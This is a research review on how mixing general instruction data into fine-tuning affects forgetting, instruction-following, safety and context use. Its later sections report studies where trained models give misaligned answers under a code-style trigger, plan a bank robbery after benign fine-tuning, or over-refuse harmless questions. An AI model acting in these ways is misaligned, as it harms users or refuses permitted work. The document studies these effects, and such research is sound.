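Training on one type of data can improve accuracy on a second type, even when training on the second lowers accuracy on the first. On Qwen3-32B, including definitions instead of an average type of data raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts, but including those questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Choosing data by its similarity to the task can't account for this difference, because similarity is the same in both directions.

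The choice of types made a large difference. Training Qwen3-32B on all seven other types raised its accuracy on the multi-fact questions only from 20% to 22%. When Siboni and Rostami dropped three types, including critiques of research methods, accuracy reached 34%. Mixtures chosen this way scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks. About 24 training runs were enough to choose a good mixture, but the estimates from the neuroscience papers transferred poorly to a collection of cancer research.

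None of their eight types is general chat data, but a collection such as Tulu 3 contains many kinds of request, and some could interfere with a particular task while others help. Some kinds of general data also fail to protect instruction-following. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), training on the 150,000 longest examples from a general collection improved competition maths but lowered IFEval by 6.5 points. Among maths examples, short ones that the model could already predict well preserved IFEval better.

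The best shares of general data range from one third to two thirds, so there's no good case for a universal ratio. A developer could reasonably start at around 30% and try one lower and one higher share. If the training budget allows, they could add the general data to the full task data rather than replacing some of it.

### Robustness at different ratios

IFEval and MT-Bench don't measure whether a model handles a reworded task instruction or obeys a changed one. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on different mixtures of moral judgements and Tulu 3 data. The average score on ten general benchmarks stayed between 70.8 and 71.2 at every ratio, including with no Tulu 3 data.

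Yet the model trained only on moral judgements couldn't produce the output format that a later test required, so Zeng and Mai couldn't score it. Every model trained on some general data could produce it. The models therefore differed seriously in whether they could do what a new prompt asked, even though their benchmark scores were flat. The base model couldn't produce the format either, so training on moral data had failed to teach this ability rather than destroying it. Zeng and Mai also did only one training run at each ratio.

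Scialom and colleagues tested changed instructions more deliberately. They trained their model to write headlines containing one given word, then asked for headlines containing two or three. The model included the single word 77% of the time, both words at least half the time, and all three about 40% of the time. It followed these unseen instructions fairly well, but the researchers ran this test only with $r = 1\%$, so we can't tell whether the replayed data was responsible or whether more of it would have helped.

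The evidence on rewording has a similar gap. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 25% standard prompts and 75% varied ones, and the variation in scores across wordings roughly halved. This result covers only one ratio, and it concerns different wordings of the same problems, not the share of unrelated instructions. Choi's before-and-after comparisons added no general data.

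None of these studies measures robustness to reworded prompts at several proportions of general data. Zeng and Mai's accidental result is the only one that compares how well models follow a changed instruction at different proportions.

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. A developer could train the film-review classifier with five different proportions of general data, once with that data replacing reviews and once with it added to them, and repeat each run three times. That comes to about 30 training runs, compared with the 751 that Siboni and Rostami carried out. The developer would score each model on accuracy with the training instruction, variation across new wordings, accuracy on reversed labels, and IFEval.

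## Does it matter which model wrote the answers in the general data?

The answers in the general data can come from people, a stronger model, or the model about to be trained. The model's own answers usually protect general instruction-following best, but the advantage is modest. In the most careful comparison so far, task training alone lowered the IFEval score by 44.9 points. Adding general data with answers from other sources reduced that loss by 37.5 points, and switching to the model's own answers reduced it by another 3.4.

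### Replaying the initial model's answers

That comparison comes from Shi and colleagues, who call their method InstructReplay. It works as follows:

1. Before task training, the initial model answers 9,600 general prompts once, in its normal chat format. The prompts cover instruction-following, academic questions, maths, code and translation. Nobody checks the answers, and generation stops at 512 tokens.
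2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the initial model.
3. Each training step uses 32 task examples and 32 of the saved answers. The task examples contribute the usual SFT loss. On the saved answers, the model pays a penalty if its next-token probabilities differ from those of the frozen copy.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $h$ be a general prompt together with the first part of its saved answer, $p_0$ the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token and $p_\theta$ those of the model in training. The penalty at that position is

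$$
D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v \mid h) \log \frac{p_0(v \mid h)}{p_\theta(v \mid h)}
$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. This version is called forward KL, and the frozen copy's probabilities do the weighting. Suppose the frozen copy would begin a letter in either of two ways, each with a probability of 0.5. If training shifts these to 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty is 1.61. If nothing has shifted, it is zero and exerts no pull on the weights.

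Shi and colleagues multiply the average penalty by 0.25 and add it to the task loss. With a weight of 4, Qwen3-4B forgot slightly less but also learned a quarter less. The saved answers totaled about 3 million tokens per model, roughly ten times the task data, but training on the biomedical facts took at most 2.2 GPU-hours.

### What the controls isolate

The penalty acts directly only on the text where the developer applies it, and it affects the model's behaviour elsewhere only through the shared weights. Shi and colleagues therefore tried it on other text, and also tried replacing it with ordinary SFT. These are averages over the same six runs:

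| Added to the task training | IFEval change | Average general loss | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Penalty on the task answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Penalty on unprompted samples | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT on the dataset's answers to general prompts | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| SFT on the model's own answers to the same prompts | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Penalty on the model's own answers (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

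Applying the penalty to the task answers barely helped IFEval scores. Those answers are short, so the penalty covered only about a tenth as many positions as in InstructReplay, which may explain part of the difference. The unprompted samples are a fairer comparison because they had exactly as many tokens as the saved answers. The initial model wrote them from a start marker alone, with no request and no chat template. They protected IFEval scores much less than answers to real prompts did, so the text has to resemble the situations in which people will use the model, even when the model wrote it.

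The two SFT rows are the cleanest test of whether it matters who wrote the answers, because they use the same prompts and the same loss function. General scores fell more than twice as much with the dataset's answers as with the model's own. Some of that gap comes from SmolLM3, which lost 18.2 and 12.3 points on MMLU after training on the dataset's answers. About half of the academic answers began with an empty block meant for private reasoning, while none of the model's own answers did. Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and retrained, but MMLU didn't recover, and they couldn't find the cause. Without SmolLM3, the average drop is still 5.8 points with the dataset's answers and 2.4 with the model's own (calculated from their scores). In one of the six runs, the dataset's answers did very slightly better.

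This result comes from one dataset and three small models, and another collection of answers might do less harm. But Thinking Machines found something similar with its company assistant. Chat answers from Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, preserved its chat abilities better than answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. If answer quality were what mattered, the larger model's answers should have done at least as well.

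The source of the task answers matters too. Shi and colleagues showed the initial model each correct task answer, had it rewrite the answer in its own words, and then trained on the rewrites without any general data. The loss in general performance fell from 28.1 to 11.5 points, and the task gain fell from 15.2 to 12.7. This could suit a developer who has no general prompts, but it preserved general performance much less well than replay did.

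### On-policy distillation

As training changes the model's weights, answers saved from the initial model become less typical of what the current model would write. On-policy data avoids this problem because the model writes new answers as it trains.

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only grades them, token by token. Thinking Machines grades with reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions. With the initial model as teacher, it is

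$$
D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid h) \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid h)}{p_0(v \mid h)}
$$

In the letter example, reverse KL is only 0.64, because the student has merely dropped one of two openings that the teacher often uses. If instead the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the student's are 0.5 each, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64. Forward KL therefore mainly penalizes a student for failing to produce outputs that the teacher would produce, while reverse KL mainly penalizes it for producing outputs that the teacher wouldn't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the key difference is which distribution the samples come from.

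In practice, nobody has to compute the whole sum. If the student writes a token that the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.01, that token gets a penalty of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, and training makes it less likely in that context.

Thinking Machines used this to repair its company assistant after the mixed training on documents and chat data. The original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, and the student answered general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The IFEval score rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original model's 85%, and the knowledge score rose from 36% to 41%. The knowledge gain is more surprising because the teacher knew less about the company than the student did. If the gain isn't noise, the knowledge must already have been in the student's weights, and the repair made the student better at using it. Zheng and colleagues similarly brought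 back facts with a little retraining.

A small experiment by the blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, suggests that a flawed teacher may not matter much. The task was to fix a bug in a program while changing as little else as possible. An SFT-trained model had learned to do this but lost some of its general coding ability, and nrehiew used it as the teacher for a fresh student. The student did the task better than its teacher and scored 29.7% on a general coding benchmark, compared with the teacher's 28.6%. That 1.1-point gap is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement by itself, but the student clearly didn't become worse than its teacher. Another student, whose better teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning, scored 31.4%.

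### Why SFT on a model's own answers can still do harm

Qwen3-32B's IFEval score fell when Thinking Machines trained it only on its own answers. This seems to contradict the results of Shi and colleagues, whose models kept nearly all of their instruction-following when task training was combined with SFT on their own answers.

The findings conflict mostly because the teams made different comparisons. Shi and colleagues' models still lost 4 points on IFEval with replay, which is a good result only in comparison with the 45 points they lost without it. Thinking Machines' own mixture shows the same pattern, with a loss of 6 points instead of 40. Training on a model's own answers can limit how much other data change its behaviour. When no other data are changing it, the answers have no damage to prevent, and any drift they cause shows up as a loss.

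Thinking Machines attributes such drift to chance differences between each batch of sampled answers and the model's true probabilities. If that is right, InstructReplay's penalty should do better than SFT on the same answers, because the penalty uses the full probabilities at each position instead of a single sampled token.

The penalty did slightly better, with an average loss of 2.4 points compared with 3.1. But when Shi and colleagues combined learning and forgetting into one score, the difference between the two versions was within the margin of error in all six runs. So randomness in the sampled tokens probably explains little of the remaining loss in their runs. However, they trained for only 300 steps, and the drift might matter more in a longer run. A direct test would be to train one model on its saved answers with no task data, once with SFT and once with the penalty, and track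 IFEval throughout.

On-policy distillation protects against such drift in two ways. The student keeps generating new answers, so training always acts on its current behaviour, and the teacher stays fixed, so training pulls the student back towards a constant target.

### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Reinforcement learning is also on-policy, since the model writes its own answers throughout training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared it with SFT on correct answers written by the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others, including maths and safety tests. (Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and a negative loss is a small gain.)

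| Model | Trained task | SFT: task gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: task gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

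SFT on Countdown also made Llama-3.1-8B worse at ordinary chat. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's, its win rate was 41.6% before training, 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

Some of these SFT losses come from poor training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the worst case in the table, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched reinforcement learning's gain and caused essentially no loss on other tasks. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the task score by 1 point but kept scores elsewhere 9 points higher, so a developer who picked settings by task score alone would choose the more damaging ones.

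Chen and colleagues had found that models trained on their own answers learned too little at a lower learning rate. The batch size may explain the disagreement. Smaller batches mean more steps in each pass through the data, which gives a model trained at a low rate more chance to learn.

But tuning may not remove the whole gap. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different settings for each method and compared each method's best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning still kept more of the model's earlier abilities at the same task score, most clearly in maths.

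They explain this by how far the training answers are from what the model would have said anyway. They illustrate the idea with a small image-recognition experiment. A network is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so many labelings are equally correct. SFT taught the network one arbitrary labeling, while reinforcement learning let it settle on whichever correct answers it already tended to give. The network forgot an earlier task, recognising clothes, more slowly with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

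Shenfeld and colleagues then found the correct labeling closest to the network's original probabilities and trained the network on it with SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So SFT doesn't inherently cause heavy forgetting, and the choice of answers can matter more than the choice of method. In the digit experiment, the forward KL between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language models, it explained 71%.

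Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and how far a model moved from its original behaviour. In one case, training Llama-3.2-1B on its own MMLU answers changed its behaviour less than training it on the larger model's answers, but it lost more on other tasks (34.6 points compared with 28.9).

That case is part of wider evidence against collecting a model's own task answers only once. Chen and colleagues had each initial model answer the training questions, then trained it on the correct answers. For the two smallest models, this did less damage than training on the larger model's answers in only three of six comparisons. Keeping only correct answers changes the distribution, so even the first training step moves the model away from its original behavior. When Chen and colleagues instead collected fresh answers at the start of every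 pass through the data, SFT reached a similar or higher task score with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step, as reinforcement learning requires.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes produces, and a model that has never seen a company's documents will almost never guess what they contain. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning can't teach new knowledge well, which would rule it out for both the company assistant and Shi and colleagues' biomedical facts. It is better suited to improving a skill the model already partly has. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, it also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

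### Self-distillation from example answers

Many developers have example answers but no automatic way to rate new ones. For this situation, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question, an example answer and an instruction to respond in its own way, while the student receives only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

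For this to work, the teacher has to be good at the task without simply copying. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B got 42% of questions right unaided and 100% with the matching example in its prompt. The teacher also behaved more like the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL of 0.68 compared with 1.26. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn with this method, it kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained by SFT lost each skill once training moved to the next.

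Their theory calls for reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, so the direction of the comparison probably doesn't explain what protects the model. Both versions compare the two sets of probabilities on text the student writes.

The advantage over SFT shrinks if both methods have well-chosen settings. Joshi and colleagues selected settings for each by adding the task gain to the change on general abilities, which included IFEval, and then tested Qwen2.5-7B:

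| Task | SFT: gain | SFT: general loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are about equal on the first two tasks, but self-distillation is clearly better on the legal questions. With general loss limited to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on those questions, while self-distillation could gain 18.5. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, which is useful to anyone who can't test many.

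Self-distillation did badly on new facts. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the models learned little more than half as much from it as from standard fine-tuning, and their scores on general benchmarks still fell by 14.2 points. The experiment used one learning rate for all the methods that train every weight, so self-distillation might have done better with other settings. A model that has just read an unfamiliar fact in its prompt may also be a less useful teacher than one that has seen how to use a tool. Self-distillation took more computing time than InstructReplay on all three models.

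The hidden example can also teach the student to check its work less. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied five models that reason at length before answering. After self-distillation from a teacher that could see the solution, the models' accuracy on competition maths fell by up to 17% in relative terms. A teacher that can see the solution has little need to reconsider, so it penalises the student for doubting and checking its work. The trained models did less of both. Distillation from a larger teacher without the solution improved the models, but giving that teacher the solution reversed the gains. A test of general instruction-following could easily miss this loss because it is in the trained skill itself.

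### Limiting the change in the weights

All of these methods are meant to keep the model's behaviour close to what it was before fine-tuning. LoRA instead limits how the weights can change, by training only a low-rank correction to them. It needs no general data or second model, so it is an obvious method to try first.

LoRA is a disappointing way to protect instruction-following. Both Thinking Machines' assistant and Shi and colleagues' models learned less with LoRA and still lost some of their instruction-following. The protection was also uneven in Shi and colleagues' experiment. When Qwen3-4B learned biomedical facts, it lost 10 IFEval points with LoRA and 33 with full fine-tuning, but its score on short programs fell from 59% to 17% with LoRA and to 16% with full fine-tuning.

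The size of the weight change only partly explains forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that this is why SFT overwrites earlier learning. But in the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured size. Some large changes did no harm, and some small ones did a lot. Even a low-rank correction can alter the model's answers to almost every prompt if it acts on something those answers share, such as their length.

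Models fine-tuned with LoRA can also stop following changed instructions. The Qwen3-235B model that kept answering in English when told to use Spanish was trained with LoRA.

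## What does general instruction data fail to fix, or make worse?

Even when general instruction data makes up most of the training set, it does little to stop a model from learning to ignore one particular instruction. The team whose Qwen3-235B model learned to answer in English regardless of its language tag had expected training on thousands of other instructions to counteract this. They repeated their experiments with 90% unrelated data from Alpaca or OpenOrca, two open collections of prompts with answers written by other models, but the model generally still stopped obeying the instruction that had never varied in training.

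Only a tenth of the training examples now came from the task. If the general examples had no effect, the model would have needed about ten times as many steps to become hardwired. In most settings it needed fewer than that, so it became hardwired after seeing fewer task examples than it did without the general data. The team doesn't know exactly why. Their step counts are imprecise, so the result is better evidence that the general data gave no protection than that it made matters worse.

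The source of the answers made some difference here too. Mixing in the initial model's own answers to OpenOrca prompts preserved its other abilities better and reduced hardwiring more than mixing in Alpaca data did. The team warns that this may not suit a developer trying to train away an unwanted behaviour, because a model's own answers can pass on a trait that isn't visible in them.

### Why general scores can recover while one habit stays

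A simplified version of the film-review classifier shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the strength of its habit of giving a sentiment label:

$$
s = u + c\,t + b\,f
$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the prompt contains a film review, and $f$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a sentiment label. The weight $u$ produces labels for any prompt, $c$ produces them whenever there is a review, and $b$ produces them only when the prompt asks for them.

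| Prompt | Correct $s$ | Model's $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Review, with a request for its sentiment | 1 | $u + c + b$ |
| General request without a review | 0 | $u$ |
| Review, with a request for a summary | 0 | $u + c$ |

The task data contain only top-row prompts, and the general data contain only middle-row prompts. Fitting both datasets requires $u = 0$ and $c + b = 1$. A model with $b = 1$ and $c = 0$ follows its instructions, while one with $c = 1$ and $b = 0$ labels every review it is given. Both models fit the mixed data perfectly, and IFEval doesn't distinguish them because its prompts contain no film reviews.

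This explains why general data wouldn't necessarily prevent training from shifting weight from $b$ to $c$, but not why training would cause that shift. In a real network the same weights affect all three kinds of prompt, so general data may give some indirect protection. But only examples like those in the bottom row, which pair a review with a different request, act on $c$ directly.

### Bad behaviour that survives near the training data

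If the task data teach a model something harmful, adding general data can stop the behaviour from appearing in ordinary tests but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the task. Training on insecure code alone can cause emergent misalignment, or bad behaviour in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

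They tested the models on eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a Python string, as if it were filling in a piece of code:

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
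|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |

Raising the share of general data from 10% to 80% made little difference to GPT-4o under this prompt. Some misaligned answers still appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write the general answers itself, expecting them to work better for that model, but this didn't prevent the problem either.

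General data that looked more like the harmful data hid the behaviour in the same way. In another experiment, the training set was all recipes, and the 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. After training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a standard truthfulness test did not change.

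Training on general data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. That was ten times the rate without the prompt, but far below the 22.3% in the mixed experiment. The amount of general data may explain some of the difference.

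Clean data can even bring out a conditional behaviour that wouldn't otherwise appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on examples associated with an unwanted trait, all with a cue in the prompt. These examples alone had little or no effect on ordinary conversation. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the cue, the models began to show the trait whenever the cue was present.

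The classifier formula helps to explain this, with $t$ now standing for the task and $f$ for the cue. Without clean examples, the model can learn to link the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in conversations that don't involve that task. Clean examples of the same task push $c$ towards 0, which leaves the cue as the only explanation for the trait. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model along these lines but call it a simplified hypothesis. For instance, it doesn't explain why enough of the original examples sometimes produced the trait without any clean data.

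Unrelated instruction data provides much less of this contrast. In most of the experiments, it had no effect without closely matched clean examples, and when combined with them, it weakened their effect but did not always eliminate it.

This is the same process that makes contrasting instructions useful. A developer wants the model's behaviour to depend on the instruction, not on accidental differences between data sources, such as a template that appears only in the task data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such differences before mixing, though they haven't tested this. Their results also mean that a developer can't establish that a batch of data is harmless by training only on that batch.

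### General data can weaken refusals

Ordinary instruction data can make a chat model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times, with only 1,600 examples per run. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

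| Training data | Kind | Runs that weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three GSM8K cases involved OLMo-2-13B. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B began to plan a bank robbery it had previously refused to help with, but it still refused when trained on the same amount of maths data instead.

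The models hadn't lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. For each initial model, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart its scores for the two groups were:

$$
d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}
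$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation. At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation, including models that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, and the others kept 87%. The harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless ones there, and those that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest.

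This is further evidence that fine-tuning can leave an ability in place but change whether the model uses it. However, the probes don't show that the drift causes the compliance. A probe for an irrelevant property, request length, also lost much of its separation at the end of the template, but its losses tracked refusal much less closely.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, had already drawn this distinction between instruction-style and task-style data, and found that ordinary task data was unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, dispute that. In their experiments, training on tasks such as maths and translation weakened safety, especially at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Cao and colleagues used the same rate for LoRA, but they trained on far fewer examples and adjusted only the attention layers,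 which may be why their task-trained models mostly kept refusing. Alpaca still did more damage than task data in a small amount of training.

Cao and colleagues trained on each collection by itself, so Alpaca might do less harm if it made up only 30% of a task dataset. It might also do less harm if its answers came from the initial model. In either case, an improved IFEval score would not show whether refusals had changed.

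Adding more harmless data does not reliably restore lost safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) identifies certain harmless examples that weaken a model's safety. It found that when these examples made up only a small share of the data, ordinary examples diluted their effect, but adding ordinary examples only partly reversed the loss.

### Adding safety examples

The obvious remedy is to add some harmful requests with safe answers to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 such examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000, or roughly 3% of the data, greatly reduced harmful answers without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. They started from base models with no safety training, so they were teaching refusal rather than preserving it.

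With 2,000 safety examples, the model was also overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, such as one about where to shoot a photo. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide…") than models trained on such instructions. Eiras and colleagues similarly found that safety examples work better when they match the format of the task data.

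A small share of safety data doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples and trained Llama-3-8B on seven tasks in turn. These are the average rates of unsafe answers to harmful prompts:

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Chosen at random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Chosen at random, then rewritten in the style of the task | 20.5% | 6.1% |
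| Chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in the dataset. Random examples from another public safety dataset cut the rate by more than half. Rewriting the BeaverTails examples to match the task prevented the increase, but left the model no safer than it was with no safety data.

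DataRx looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. It first averages the model's internal representations of known refusals and of known compliant answers, which gives two reference points, $C_r$ and $C_c$, in each of the network's $L$ layers. It then scores any request $x$ with an answer $y$ by which reference point the pair is closer to:

$$
R(x, y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ \cos\!\left(h^l(x,y), C_r^l\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l(x,y), C_c^l\right) \right]
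$$

where $h^l$ is the representation in layer $l$. The method picks the examples for which $R$ is much higher with the dataset's safe answer than with the model's own answer. If the model already refuses a request, the two scores are similar and the example has little to teach it.

Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points, but safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Changing what the safe answers say may reduce these refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares answers that only state a refusal with answers that only give the reasons. After training on 1,024 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered about two thirds of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests if the examples gave reasons, and only a quarter if they contained stock refusals. In both cases it complied with 3% or less of the harmful requests.

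### Less use of the information in the prompt

General instruction tuning can also make a model rely less on what the user supplied. A booking assistant with this problem might give typical opening hours instead of the ones in its prompt. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models on finding one sentence in a long irrelevant text. Most made more errors than their base versions when the prompt used the chat template. Removing the template reduced their errors. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

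The models therefore still had the ability, as with refusals. The template shifted their attention (the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens) away from the user's text. Artificially shifting it back recovered only part of the loss and slightly lowered scores on questions that also required arithmetic, so attention probably doesn't fully explain the loss.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked how much models relied on the prompt during training on three general collections, including Alpaca. Reliance rose at first and then fell, even as scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to examples whose supplied text repeats what the model already knows. Early in training, the examples that can't be answered without the supplied text have the highest loss, so training on them makes the model rely more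 on that text. Once the model has learned those, it can lower the loss further on the other examples by using its own knowledge, which moves attention away from the prompt.

Adding examples in which the supplied text contradicts common knowledge helped only on similar tasks. The translation models that learned to control formality had the same limitation.

Wang and colleagues tried marking the relevant examples instead. They measured the attention from each answer to the user's text and classed between 10% and 23% of the instructions in three collections as context-dependent. During training they attached a special token to these instructions, and at test time they attached it to every prompt.

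| Training data | Model | Sentence retrieval, standard → marked | MT-Bench, standard → marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Llama-2-7B | 33.8% → 70.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 89.6% → 94.0% | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | Llama-2-7B | 98.5% → 97.3% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 100% → 100% | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM | Llama-2-7B | 73.8% → 92.5% | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 98.5% → 98.7% | 7.11 → 7.53 |

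The marker helped most where retrieval was poor after standard training. It lowered the general MT-Bench rating in three of these six cases, perhaps because the model also associated the marker with the style of the marked examples. The method deliberately uses conditionalization, training the model to behave differently when the marker is present, so someone has to add the marker whenever the supplied text matters.

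Choosing general data that comes with supporting text is a simpler option. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on such examples relied more on the information they were given and less on stored knowledge. But *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3 models of several sizes, training with more supporting text raised accuracy when the prompt contained correct information and generally lowered it when the information was missing or wrong. Such training may suit a booking assistant whose prompt comes from the restaurant, but not a medical assistant whose users paste in whatever they have found online.

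## Do judges, moderation models and robots show the same problem?

Robots and automated judges often keep to their trained behaviour when the instruction changes, and developers of moderation models describe the same problem. Developers expect to give all three new instructions after training, such as new criteria for judges, new rules for moderation models and new commands for robots. Few studies compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, so it's often unclear how much of the problem fine-tuning caused.

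### Judges that keep their old criteria

A judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. Some judges pick the better of two answers, while others give a single answer a score. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four fine-tuned judges on both kinds of grading:

| Judge | Trained to | Comparing: accuracy | Scoring: correlation with reference scores |
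|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Compare | 82.4% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | Compare | 66.4% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | Compare and score | 77.8% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | Score | 24.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | No judge training | 84.2% | 0.74 |

(GPT-4 also supplied the reference verdicts for both tests, which flatters its own results.)

The judges did much worse at the kind of grading they hadn't learned. Prometheus failed partly because of the task's format, since its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. Auto-J had learned both to score and to compare, and it scored answers better than the two judges that had only learned to compare. This fits the idea that varied training instructions help, although Auto-J is also larger and started from a different base model.

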